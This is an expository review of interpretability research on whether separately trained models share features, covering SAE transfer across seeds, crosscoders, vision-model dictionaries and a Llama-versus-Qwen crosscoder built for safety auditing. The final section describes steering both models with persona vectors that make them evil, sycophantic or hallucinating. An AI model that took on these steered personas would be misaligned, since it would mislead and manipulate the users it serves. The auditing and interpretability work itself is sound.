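$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = (2,1), \qquad 2\,(0,1) + 1\,(-1,0) = (-1,2)$$

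The networks have identical features, but the cosine similarity between their directions for French is 0. It would be 0.5 after a rotation of 60 degrees and −1 after a rotation of 180 degrees. Comparing raw directions can also match the wrong features, because B's direction for French is the same as A's direction for legal.

A rotation in two dimensions turns every direction through the same angle, but in higher dimensions the angle can depend on the direction, so the cosines can differ between latents. In three dimensions, for example, a half turn about a vertical axis leaves the vertical direction unchanged (cosine 1) and reverses every horizontal one (cosine −1). If *R* is a random rotation in *d* dimensions, the cosines cluster around 0 with a spread of about 1/√*d*. For a network with 512 dimensions the spread is about 0.04, so nearly every shared latent would have a cosine close to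 zero.

### Are separately trained networks rotations of each other?

This worry is a practical one for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers read from it. Applying the same rotation to all the weights that write to the stream and all those that read from it would leave the network's function unchanged, apart from some details of normalisation. A rotated copy of a network therefore works as well as the original, but, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out, this symmetry can't by itself make two independently trained models rotations of each other.

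A rotation seems to approximate the map between two models' activations well, but not exactly. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately on different languages. Looking up the counterparts of one model's activations in another succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with the activations unchanged, and 88.7 per cent of the time after fitting a single rotation. An affine map, which can also stretch and shift the activations, fitted more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.439 against 0.689 for the rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested steering in language models, an image generator and vision transformers. A rotation achieved 81 to 92 per cent as much steering as the best linear map.

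Neither paper isolates the effect of the network seed. The most direct evidence on that comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and an accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), both by Jordan McCann, an independent researcher. This is one person's work and has not been peer-reviewed.

### McCann's study of network seeds

McCann studied networks at two scales. The smaller networks are two-layer transformers with about 104,000 parameters that read strings of three kinds of brackets. At every position they output the current bracket, the nesting depth, and whether the string is still valid. Five of them share frozen input and output weights, and another five share no weights. The larger networks are nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and 512 dimensions, trained from different seeds.

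He trained a separate SAE on each network rather than a crosscoder, then matched each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose decoder direction was most similar. The average cosine similarity of the matched pairs was 0.89 in the bracket networks and 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers of Pythia. About 98 per cent of latents had a match above 0.5.

He then applied the SAE from one network directly to the activations of another. The usual score for this is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

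$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert \mathbf{a}(x) - \hat{\mathbf{a}}(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert \mathbf{a}(x) - \bar{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2}$$

Here **ā** is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. A reconstruction that varies as much as the real activations but is unrelated to them scores about −1, because its variation adds to the error. From Pythia's second block onward, the transferred SAE scored below zero, and its average score at the worst site was −2.11.

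To correct for the rotation, McCann fitted the one that brings the two networks' activations closest together on the same text, a calculation known as orthogonal Procrustes:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_x \lVert R\,\mathbf{a}^A(x) - \mathbf{a}^B(x) \rVert^2$$

After he undid this rotation in the second network's activations, the FVE rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia and to between 0.976 and 0.990 on the bracket networks with shared input and output weights. He concluded that SAE features are universal up to a rotation.

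#### The high cosine similarities

The high cosines don't fit this conclusion. McCann says the transfer fails because the encoder reads from a rotated frame, even though the decoders agree. But a rotation turns the decoder directions too, as the derivation above shows. An SAE trained on B has to write in B's directions to rebuild B's activations. If those are A's directions after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the raw cosines should be near zero. Even the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions, the number in his smaller Pythia dictionaries, would have an average cosine of about 0.16.

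A cosine above 0.9 therefore needs another explanation, possibly the dictionary seed. If all the SAEs started from the same random directions and training barely moved them, their decoders would match whatever the networks had learned. The paper doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised. The Pythia activations came from 256 passages of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, which is very little text for training a dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also report a case in which SAEs trained on the same network from different dictionary seeds shared only 30 per cent of their latents, which makes the match between separate networks look suspiciously good. Repeating McCann's matching with a new dictionary seed for every network would show whether the cosines reflect anything the networks learned.

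#### The recovery after rotation

One of McCann's controls makes the recovered FVE weaker evidence than it looks. He tested an SAE from the bracket networks on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the FVE was between 0.94 and 0.98. He uses this figure to emphasise how badly the direct transfer fails. But it also means that an SAE can score 0.94 on vectors that contain no features, provided their mean and covariance match those of real activations. A score of 0.98 after rotation may show little more than that the rotation has aligned the means and covariances of two sets of activations.

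Firing patterns are a better test, since noise with the right covariance would not make latents fire on the right tokens. McCann ran the same text through two Pythia networks, encoded both with one SAE, and correlated each latent's activations across the two networks. The rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44. After rotation, between 15 and 51 per cent of latents had a correlation above 0.5. In the bracket networks, the average after rotation ranged from 0.27 to 0.74.

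These correlations are the best evidence in the study. The rotation recovers much shared structure that isn't visible in the raw coordinates, and two networks with unrelated features would not produce this. But at most of the sites, more than half of the latents don't fire in closely matching ways, so "universal" overstates the result. McCann notes that the rotation does not account for everything.

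The study doesn't establish that features are universal in the causal sense. McCann took steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia network and applied them unrotated to others. The vectors changed the other networks' output by 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. He calls this inverted transfer, but the measure he used on Pythia records only the size of a change, so it can't show whether the vectors pushed the output the opposite way or merely disrupted it. The useful test would be to rotate the vectors first, but the post only predicts that this would improve transfer and doesn't report a result. In the bracket networks, he also aligned the weights of two networks and used the components of one to predict how much each component of the other mattered. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69.

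#### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann's boldest claim is that the rotation is a uniform draw from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector unchanged. For any rotation in *d* dimensions,

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

where tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Under uniform sampling this sum is usually close to zero, so the distance should be close to √1024 = 32 on Pythia. The average was 31.99. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations, which describe the angles through which they turn the space, with those of simulated random rotations, and found no detectable difference.

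Many matrices that aren't random would pass both tests. For example, a matrix that moves each coordinate one place along, and the last coordinate to the first place, has a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann checked for reorderings of the coordinates and found that the nearest one was about as far away as it would be from a random matrix, but the tests would miss many other kinds of structure. The fit also sets an angle for every dimension, including any in which the activations hardly vary, where it would mostly be fitting noise. His p-value of about 1 isn't strong confirmation either, because the test assumes independent observations, while the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other and so spread out more evenly than independent draws would.

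*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the rotation between seeds is uniformly random. It compares models' own axes with the best rotation of them. The rotated axes align better with a range of linguistic and perceptual features, but the paper describes the original axes as partly canonical. If networks trained from different seeds tend to share even a few axes, the rotation between them isn't uniformly random. This hardly matters for interpreting crosscoders, because any large rotation makes the raw cosines uninformative.

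McCann says the uniformity claim needs the most scrutiny. He also acknowledges that he tested no network larger than 71 million parameters, that the main group of bracket networks shared input and output weights, and that his result on how the coordinates drift during training rests on a single pair of checkpoints. When he tried to align the networks' weights, he fell far short of the accuracy target he had set beforehand, so the evidence for a rotation applies only to activations.

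### The missing crosscoder

No published crosscoder, at any scale, appears to have been trained across networks that differ only in their seed. This is surprising, because such a crosscoder would provide the natural baseline for every other comparison. If two networks with the same architecture and data shared 80 per cent of their latents, and two networks with different architectures also shared 80 per cent, the architecture would have made no visible difference.

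The experiment would take little compute, since the nine Pythia networks are public and McCann did all his work on one consumer graphics card. It would also avoid matching latents by decoder direction, although the networks would still agree by construction because the crosscoder gives each latent a single activation shared by all of them.

### A dense network and a mixture of experts

The closest existing experiment changes the architecture as well. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) network, each layer contains several blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dense network uses all its parameters on every token. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained one network of each kind from scratch for *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. Both networks had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and made two passes over the same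 billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The MoE network's loss had an extra term to spread the work evenly among its experts.

They trained crosscoders on the output of the third layer. The best one combined BatchTopK with designated shared latents, which have one decoder direction for both networks, and explained about 87 per cent of the variance. Its latents divided as follows:

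| Label | Latents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |
| Exclusive to the dense network | 3,226 | 14% |
| Exclusive to the MoE network | 910 | 4% |

These labels are loose because Chaudhari and colleagues set their cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 on the rescaled measure of decoder length that Minder and colleagues used. A latent counts as exclusive to the dense network if its direction there is at least 1.67 times as long as in the MoE network, whereas Minder and colleagues' cut-off requires it to be at least five times as long. Many of the "exclusive" latents could therefore have a substantial direction in both networks. The distribution also lacked the three clusters that appear in fine-tuned pairs, so there was no natural place to set the cut-offs.

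Chaudhari and colleagues base their claim that the MoE network learns fewer features of its own on the difference between 3,226 and 910. With only one network of each kind, that difference could as easily come from the seeds or the scale of the activations as from the architecture. They also conclude that MoE networks develop more specialised representations, but they didn't examine what the latents respond to, and the firing rates, if anything, suggest the opposite. Specialised latents would normally fire rarely, yet latents exclusive to the MoE network fired more often than shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense network fired less often.

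#### Does the crosscoder overestimate sharing?

In an earlier attempt, a standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared, but their decoder directions in the two networks had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this to suggest that the crosscoder overestimates shared structure when networks differ substantially.

The cosines don't support that reading. The two networks were trained separately and can represent the same feature in different coordinates, so we would expect cosines near zero whether or not they had learned the same features, as in the example of French and legal text. The crosscoder may still overestimate the sharing, because a single activation per latent and the bias of BatchTopK both push the estimate up.

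The paper's best crosscoder did contain shared latents with a cosine near 1, but these were the designated ones, so their cosine isn't evidence about the networks. The 18,940 shared latents include the designated ones, and the paper doesn't report how many of those there are.

Forcing the directions to be equal makes sense for a model and its fine-tune, but much less for networks trained separately. Suppose both networks represent a concept at strength 1, along **u** in one and **v** in the other. The best single direction for both is the average, and it leaves an error in each:

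$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{2} + \frac{\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}}{2}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{2} - \frac{\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}}{2}$$

If **u** = (1, 0) and **v** = (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves half of the variance in each network unexplained. The errors, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), have equal length and opposite directions. An ordinary latent that corrected them would therefore count as shared, and its two decoder vectors would have a cosine of −1.

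This could explain why some of the shared latents that were not designated had cosines close to −1, which unrelated coordinates would almost never produce by chance in a high-dimensional space. If these latents are corrections to designated latents, they should fire on the same tokens as the latents they correct, but Chaudhari and colleagues don't report whether they do. The same mismatch may explain why the reduced penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommend for designated latents gave poor reconstructions here. A low penalty favors using these latents even where they fit badly. A much smaller reduction worked, to about 0.7 times the ordinary penalty instead of 0.1 to 0.2 times. Chaudhari and colleagues themselves attribute the problem to the greater divergence between separately trained networks.

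A fitted rotation would correct for the networks' different coordinates. Researchers could fit *R* on one set of texts, apply it to the dense network's decoder directions, and compare the results with the MoE network's directions for the same latents. If the cosines rose from near zero to near 1, the different coordinates would explain the low values. If they stayed low, the crosscoder might be overestimating how much the networks share, or the networks might have the same features in an arrangement that no rotation can match.

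To decide between those two possibilities, researchers could match latents from separately trained SAEs by their activations on one set of texts, then check whether the pairs still fire together on new texts. Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same network from different dictionary seeds would show how much agreement to expect at best, and comparing two dense networks trained from different network seeds would show how much the architecture matters. Ognev and colleagues ran some similar controls on larger language models, including a direct linear map between activations and the matching of separately trained dictionaries. If most of the 18,940 latents had a counterpart that fired on the same tokens in the other network, the crosscoder's count would be about right, even if the cosines were low.

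## Vision models trained on different tasks

In every comparison so far, the separately trained networks were trained on the same task, so the task could explain any features they shared. Two papers compare image models, whose training tasks vary far more than those of language models.

### One model encodes and all of them decode

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) compares three models. ViT learned to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. SigLIP learned to match images with their captions. DinoV2 learned from images alone, by producing consistent outputs for different crops of a picture and predicting the content of hidden parts. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches and compute an activation vector for each. The paper describes their architectures as distinct,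 but the models differ mainly in their training tasks and training data.

Image patches are the equivalent of text tokens, but they are easier to match between models because they have fixed positions in the image. The researchers adjusted DinoV2's slightly finer patch grid to fit the other two models' grids, then trained a TopK dictionary of 6,144 latents on the three models' final-layer activations for ImageNet images.

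Each model has its own encoder and decoder. At every training step, the procedure picks one model *i* at random and computes a code **z**, the list of latent activations, from that model's activations alone. Every model's decoder then has to rebuild its own model's activations from this code:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(E^{i}(\mathbf{a}^{i})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{j} = \sum_{l} z_l\,\mathbf{d}^{j}_{l}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert \mathbf{a}^{j} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{j} \rVert$$

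The step updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. If it chooses DinoV2, for example, DinoV2's encoder has to move towards a code that SigLIP's and ViT's decoders can already use.

Reconstructing the activations of two networks from a code computed from only one of them is harder than a standard crosscoder's task. Suppose that the activations of networks A and B each depend on two independent features of equal variance, one shared by both networks and one found only in that network. A standard crosscoder can reconstruct both sets of activations perfectly with three latents, because its encoders take both sets as input. A code computed from A alone contains no information about the feature found only in B, so it can explain at most half of B's variance.

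The scores are consistent with partial overlap. A model's own code explained 61 per cent of the variance for SigLIP, 77 per cent for DinoV2 and 59 per cent for ViT. Another model's code explained between 25 and 45 per cent, or about half as much on average. Separate SAEs explained about 80 per cent for DinoV2 and 70 per cent for the other two, so sharing a dictionary lowered the explained variance somewhat even when each model used its own code.

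These cross-model scores are better evidence of shared information than a crosscoder's decoder norms, because the target network contributes nothing to the code. But they don't show that the latents match one to one, since a decoder can use a latent that its own network has no feature for, as in the earlier example of legal text. The paper also gives no score for a direct linear map between the raw activations, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the dictionary and how much from real differences between the models.

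### Firing equally often and firing together

Since each model can produce a code by itself, Thasarathan and colleagues could check whether the models actually use the same latents. Their first measure, firing entropy, describes how evenly a latent's firings are spread over the *M* models. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is model *i*'s share of all the firings, then

$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

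A latent that fires equally often in all three models scores 1, and one that fires in only one model scores 0. A latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

The latents' scores formed two main groups, with peaks at 1 and about 0.6. More than 1,000 latents, at least 16 per cent of the dictionary, were at the upper peak, and few scored below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the latents at the lower peak as favouring two of the models. That is the natural reading, but a latent with 78 per cent of its firings in one model and 11 per cent in each of the others would also score about 0.62.

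Entropy is calculated from how often a latent fires in each model, regardless of which inputs cause the firings. A latent that fired on 100 patches of cat in one model, 100 of car in another and 100 of sky in the third would score a perfect 1. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, is therefore the fraction of a latent's firings in one model that occur on patches where the latent fires in all three.

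This proportion was between 50 and 80 per cent for roughly the 100 most important latents, then declined steadily. The overall figures were 27 per cent for DinoV2, 33 per cent for ViT and 34 per cent for SigLIP, so when a latent fired in one model, it usually did not fire in all three. These figures are far above chance for a rare latent. If a latent fired independently on 1 per cent of patches in each model, the proportion would be 0.01 per cent. Chance matters much more for a common latent, since independent firing on 80 per cent of patches would give a proportion of 64 per cent. The paper doesn't report firing rates, which would help show how far the top 100 exceed chance.

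The same problem affects the claim that the most universal latents are also the most important. Thasarathan and colleagues measure importance by a latent's energy, which is the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{Energy}_l = \lVert \mathbb{E}[z_l]\,\mathbf{d}_l \rVert^2$$

Energy correlated with the number of co-fires at 0.63 over all latents, and at 0.89 over those with more than 1,000 co-fires. But both quantities rise with how often a latent fires. For example, two latents might be equally strong when active and each co-fire on half of their firings. If one fires on 2,000 patches and the other on 20,000, the second has ten times as many co-fires and a hundred times the energy, although the two are equally universal. Correlating energy with the co-fire *proportion*, while holding firing rate constant, would test the claim properly.

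Energy also measures how important a latent is to the dictionary. Neither paper deletes latents or steers with them to test whether the models rely on them, so this evidence concerns the two weaker senses of universality, firing and meaning.

### What all three models represent, and what only one does

The shared latents range from simple to fairly abstract. Some respond to yellow, blue or curves, and others to thin, wiry objects or the background behind a bird. Others respond to bolts (whether metal or rubber), dogs' faces, open animal jaws and the faces of animals in a group. Thasarathan and colleagues chose the main examples from the 100 latents with the most energy, so these examples show the best of the dictionary.

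Latents that fired only in DinoV2 often responded to spatial features, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, and the corners and top faces of boxes. Several that fired only in SigLIP responded to both an object and writing about it. One responded to star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and printed notes. Both sets fit how the models were trained, since DinoV2 had to recognise a scene across different crops and SigLIP had to connect pictures with words. However, these explanations came after the results, and the researchers picked the examples by hand. A latent that fires in only one model may also have a near-duplicate in the dictionary that fires in the others.

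Even latents that fire in all three models can mean different things in each. The researchers generated images that activate a chosen latent as strongly as possible in each model. For simple patterns, DinoV2's images showed the pattern at a much larger scale. For a latent that responded to brown grass in photographs, some of the models' images also contained birds, which suggests that the latent partly tracks animals often found in such grass.

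### Forcing the models to choose the same latents

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, wanted closer agreement than this. Their dictionary adds up the outputs of all the encoders and keeps the 64 latents with the highest totals, an example of joint selection. Unlike a standard crosscoder, it then lets each network keep its own activation strength for each selected latent. The loss also rewards codes that work for other networks:

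$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s} \mathrm{err}\big(\mathbf{a}^{s}, D^{s}(\mathbf{z}^{s})\big) + \lambda \sum_{s \neq t} \mathrm{err}\big(\mathbf{a}^{t}, D^{t}(\mathbf{z}^{s})\big)$$

Here *D<sup>t</sup>* is network *t*'s decoder, and the second sum is the cross-reconstruction loss. Setting λ to 0 removes it.

The main experiment used DINOv2 and the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder processed the same images, while CLIP's text encoder processed their captions. Of the three possible pairs, CLIP's two encoders should share concepts regardless of the dictionary, because CLIP's training pushes their outputs to match.

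To compare meanings, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that activated a latent most strongly in each network and counted their labels. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity, which adds up the smaller of the two networks' counts, *m* and *n*, for every label *q* and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\sum_{q} \min(m_q,\, n_q) \;\Big/\; \sum_{q} \max(m_q,\, n_q)$$

If one network's images contain 40 cats and 10 dogs, and the other's contain 30 cats and 20 dogs, the similarity is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20) = 0.67.

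They trained versions with and without each of their two rules. They also trained a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), Thasarathan and colleagues' method, on the same data. The last column below is an estimate based on their published figures. A latent that is dead (never fires) in one network scores zero against a network where it does fire, which lowers the averages. The estimate excludes dead latents, assuming that those dead in both networks also counted as zero, which fits the spread the paper reports.

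| Selection | Cross-reconstruction loss | Average similarity | Latents active in all three networks | Estimated similarity where both networks use the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes (SPARC) | 0.80 | 84.4% | 0.95 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 | 98.2% | 0.75 |
| Solo | Yes | 0.26 | 43.6% | 0.43 |
| Solo | No | 0.17 | 85.7% | 0.18 |
| USAE | Built in | 0.22 | 45.3% | 0.38 |

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues conclude that both rules are critical. In the table, the version with solo selection and no cross-reconstruction loss amounts to three separate SAEs, so latent 100 of one network is unrelated to latent 100 of another. Its score of 0.17 is therefore a baseline for unrelated latents, which presumably score above zero because labels such as "person" are common everywhere. Joint selection raises the score from 0.17 to 0.73, even without the cross-reconstruction loss.

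### How much of the agreement is imposed

Training two networks' encoders to agree is not a flaw in itself. If the test uses new images and each network's latents are selected without using the other network, the encoders can agree only when the two networks' activations carry some of the same information.

Joint selection is different because it also operates during the test. By the paper's formulas, a latent can have an activation above zero in any network only on images where joint selection chose that latent, so every network's top 50 images come from the same pool. If a latent was selected on just 60 images, any two top-50 lists must share at least 40. Most pools are larger, with an average of roughly 1,000 images, so the rule usually doesn't force that much overlap. But one network's strong response can still bring an image into the pool for all of them. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues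 make clear that the rule is also why SPARC has no latents active in only some of the networks.

We therefore can't infer from the score of 0.80 how similar the networks are. A direct check would be to let each network select features on its own from the trained dictionary. Ognev and colleagues later did this with language models, and SPARC's agreement largely disappeared. Another check, which neither paper reports, would be to train on mismatched pairs, with DINOv2's activations for one image beside CLIP's for a different one. Any agreement that remained would come from the method.

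The solo version with the cross-reconstruction loss is more informative. Among latents that both networks use, the estimated similarity rises from 0.18 to 0.43, and the USAE reaches 0.38. These figures are much lower than 0.80, but joint selection did not contribute to them. The USAE's figure may be too low, because the USAE probably trained badly on the new data. It explained only 11 per cent of DINOv2's variance from DINOv2's own code, compared with 77 per cent in the original paper.

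Other results in *SPARC* also suggest that the alignment score overstates what joint selection achieves. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could predict each of 432 image labels. The full method did worse than all three reduced versions for every network, though the differences were mostly small. The researchers also used captions to locate objects in pictures through DINOv2, which was trained without text. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.143 with joint selection and 0.129 with solo selection, a far smaller gap than in the alignment scores.

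Thasarathan and colleagues checked their dictionary against an SAE trained separately on each model. Both dictionaries describe the same network in the same coordinates, so their decoder directions can be compared directly. After pairing the latents one to one, they found a cosine similarity above 0.5 for 38 per cent of latents in ViT, 26 per cent in DinoV2 and 23 per cent in SigLIP. Random directions produced no such matches.

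They take the unmatched majority as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be right, but Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same network from different seeds can also differ in most of their latents. The matches are more informative. The 1,000 latents with the most co-fires resembled those of the separate SAEs more closely than the rest did, with average cosines of 0.65 in DinoV2, 0.52 in ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP. Nothing in a separate SAE's training favours shared concepts, so this is good evidence that many of the most widely shared latents are not products of the joint training.

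The dictionary still explained between 45 and 75 per cent of each model's variance on sets of textures and celebrity faces, which were unlike the images it was trained on, and the patterns of co-firing were similar. The latents are therefore unlikely to reflect only peculiarities of ImageNet. However, all three models still respond to the same image, so properties of the image itself could account for some of the agreement.

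An appendix to *SPARC* gives evidence on the effect of the training task by comparing five image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2, ViT and Swin, a transformer with a different internal layout from ViT's. With each network selecting alone, CLIP's activations were easiest to predict from SigLIP 2's code (59 per cent of the variance) and SigLIP 2's from CLIP's (54 per cent). Both networks had learned to match images with text. ViT's activations were easiest to predict from Swin's code, at 52 per cent, compared with 44 per cent from DINOv2's. ViT and Swin had both learned to classify images, although ViT's architecture is more like DINOv2's. Predictions of Swin's own activations failed completely, even from its own code, so comparisons with Swin work in only one direction. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Within those limits, the image models share a good deal across tasks,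 and more when their tasks are alike.

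## Llama against Qwen: language models from different makers

Comparing language models from different companies is a harder test of universality than comparing a model with its fine-tune. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of such models in February 2026, and describe their work as the first use of crosscoders across architectures.

The main pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both are transformers with about 8 billion parameters, so their designs differ less than the phrase "across architectures" might suggest. The study was designed to find differences that a safety auditor should know about, rather than to measure how much the models share, which limits what its results can show about universality.

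### Matching text that two models split differently

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote an algorithm that goes through both token sequences together. If the next token on each side has the same text, the algorithm pairs their activations. If not, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, then pairs the activations of the last token on each side.

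For example, one model may read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The algorithm adds "9" to the second side so that the texts match, then pairs the activations for "1989" with those for "9". If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other into "unhapp" and "iness", the algorithm builds up the full word on both sides and makes one pair from the four tokens, "happiness" with "iness". Using the last token makes sense because these models compute a token's activations from the text up to that point, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole word. But those activations also reflect the last token itself, which can differ between the models, so some apparent differences between the models could come from how they split the text.

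The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen. Most of the eight failures were chat texts, often with unusual quotation marks, emoji or symbols. The algorithm also skips special tokens, which normally include the markers between turns of a conversation. Minder and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the latents exclusive to a chat model fire mainly on such markers, so this comparison probably misses some real differences between chat models.

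Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers of the two models, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. They rescaled the activations so that neither model would dominate the reconstruction error, and excluded any with a norm more than twice the median. Some of Qwen's were ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with BatchTopK keeping an average of 200 active per token, and it reached an FVE of 0.817. FVE measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the two models' activations. Two separate SAEs placed side by side could score as well with no shared latents, so it doesn't measure how much the models share.

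### Latents reserved for each model

They first trained a standard crosscoder and looked for exclusive latents in the usual way, by relative decoder norm. Even the most one-sided latents had some decoder length in the other model. The 500 that leaned most towards Llama averaged 0.888, which means a decoder vector about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen. The 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.165, or about five times as long in Qwen. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required a ratio of at least 19 to count a latent as exclusive, so the typical latent in either group would not qualify.

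The leftover length may be weak evidence that both networks have a feature. BatchTopK does little to remove a short direction, and a decoder can learn one for a feature its network lacks, as in the earlier example of legal text. If the leftover length did show that both networks have these features, universality would be almost complete, because these 1,000 latents make up less than 1 per cent of the dictionary and all the others are more evenly balanced.

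Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the lack of clearly exclusive latents as a bias in the method, and built the dedicated feature crosscoder to counter it. It divides the dictionary before training into a set *A* for the first model, a set *B* for the second, and a shared set *S*. Each model's activations are rebuilt only from its own set and the shared one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A = \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A + \mathbf{c}^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B = \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B + \mathbf{c}^B$$

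A latent in *A* has no encoder or decoder for the second model, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. The main version reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary, about 6,550 latents, for each model and left about 118,000 shared.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, compares crosscoders to bilingual dictionaries. A standard crosscoder is like a dictionary that must give every French word an English equivalent, and so translates *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The new design adds a section for words found only in French and another for words found only in English.

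The training procedure has no way to leave the latents reserved for exclusive concepts unused. If someone trained this crosscoder on two identical copies of one network, neither copy would have any exclusive concepts, but about 13,100 latents would still be reserved for them. Training would fill many of these with concepts that both copies have. An extra term in the loss even revives latents that have stopped firing. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't run this control, but they did run similar preliminary tests on base models and fine-tunes. In those tests they found "mirror features", a problem that earlier researchers had reported, in which similar latents appear in both models' reserved sets.

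### A test with known concepts

Since nobody knows which features real models share, Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the design on synthetic activations. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 51 exclusive to each model. The second model's directions were a random linear transformation of the first's, plus a shift, so the two models had different coordinates. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction, a threshold that unrelated directions in 256 dimensions would practically never reach.

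They compared the new design with a standard crosscoder and with one that had the designated shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommend. All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the delay was shortest with reserved latents.

The new design also recovered the largest proportion of the exclusive concepts. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the situation with real models. But it usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it labelled exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. The paper plots the recovery rate and the false positives against dictionary size, averaged over five seeds.

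Some false positives are unavoidable when the reserved set is too large. If a model has 51 exclusive concepts and the dictionary reserves 102 latents for that model, even a crosscoder that finds all 51 has 51 more latents that must be dead, duplicated or wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these false positives because an auditor can check a false alarm but can't check a difference the tool missed. For studying universality, false positives are worse than misses, because every shared concept labelled exclusive makes the models look more different than they are.

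The synthetic test also assumes universality, because its two models have the same concepts along different directions, apart from the 102 exclusive ones. It can therefore show that a crosscoder finds shared features where they exist, but not that Llama and Qwen share features.

### Transferring personas from Llama to Qwen

The main evidence for shared features in the real models comes from steering. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three "persona vectors" from Llama, which are directions that make it act evil, hallucinate (make up facts), or be sycophantic (flatter and agree with the user). Another group's method finds these directions without an SAE or a crosscoder, so the choice of directions did not depend on the dictionary.

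To translate a persona vector **v**<sup>A</sup> for Qwen, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of those same ten latents, weighted by the similarities:

$$w_i = \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^A, \mathbf{v}^A), \qquad \mathbf{v}^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector and added it to Qwen's activations.

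| Persona | Highest similarity to one latent | Closest latents | Llama, original vector | Qwen, translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Emotional first-person language, sarcasm, blog-style writing | Excessive flattery and agreement | Excessive flattery and agreement |
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture and sadism, manipulation, attempts to bypass safety measures | Dark and nihilistic | Manipulative and predatory |
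| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal style, corporate and legal language, numbered lists | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |

The translation worked best for sycophancy, where the two models' replies were very similar. The evil persona stayed malicious, but its style changed. The result for hallucination is harder to interpret, because few of the ten latents are obviously connected with making things up. One of those few responds to satirical news.

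The low similarities show that no single latent captures a persona, but ten together can come much closer. If the ten Llama directions had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another, their weighted average would have a cosine similarity with the persona vector of

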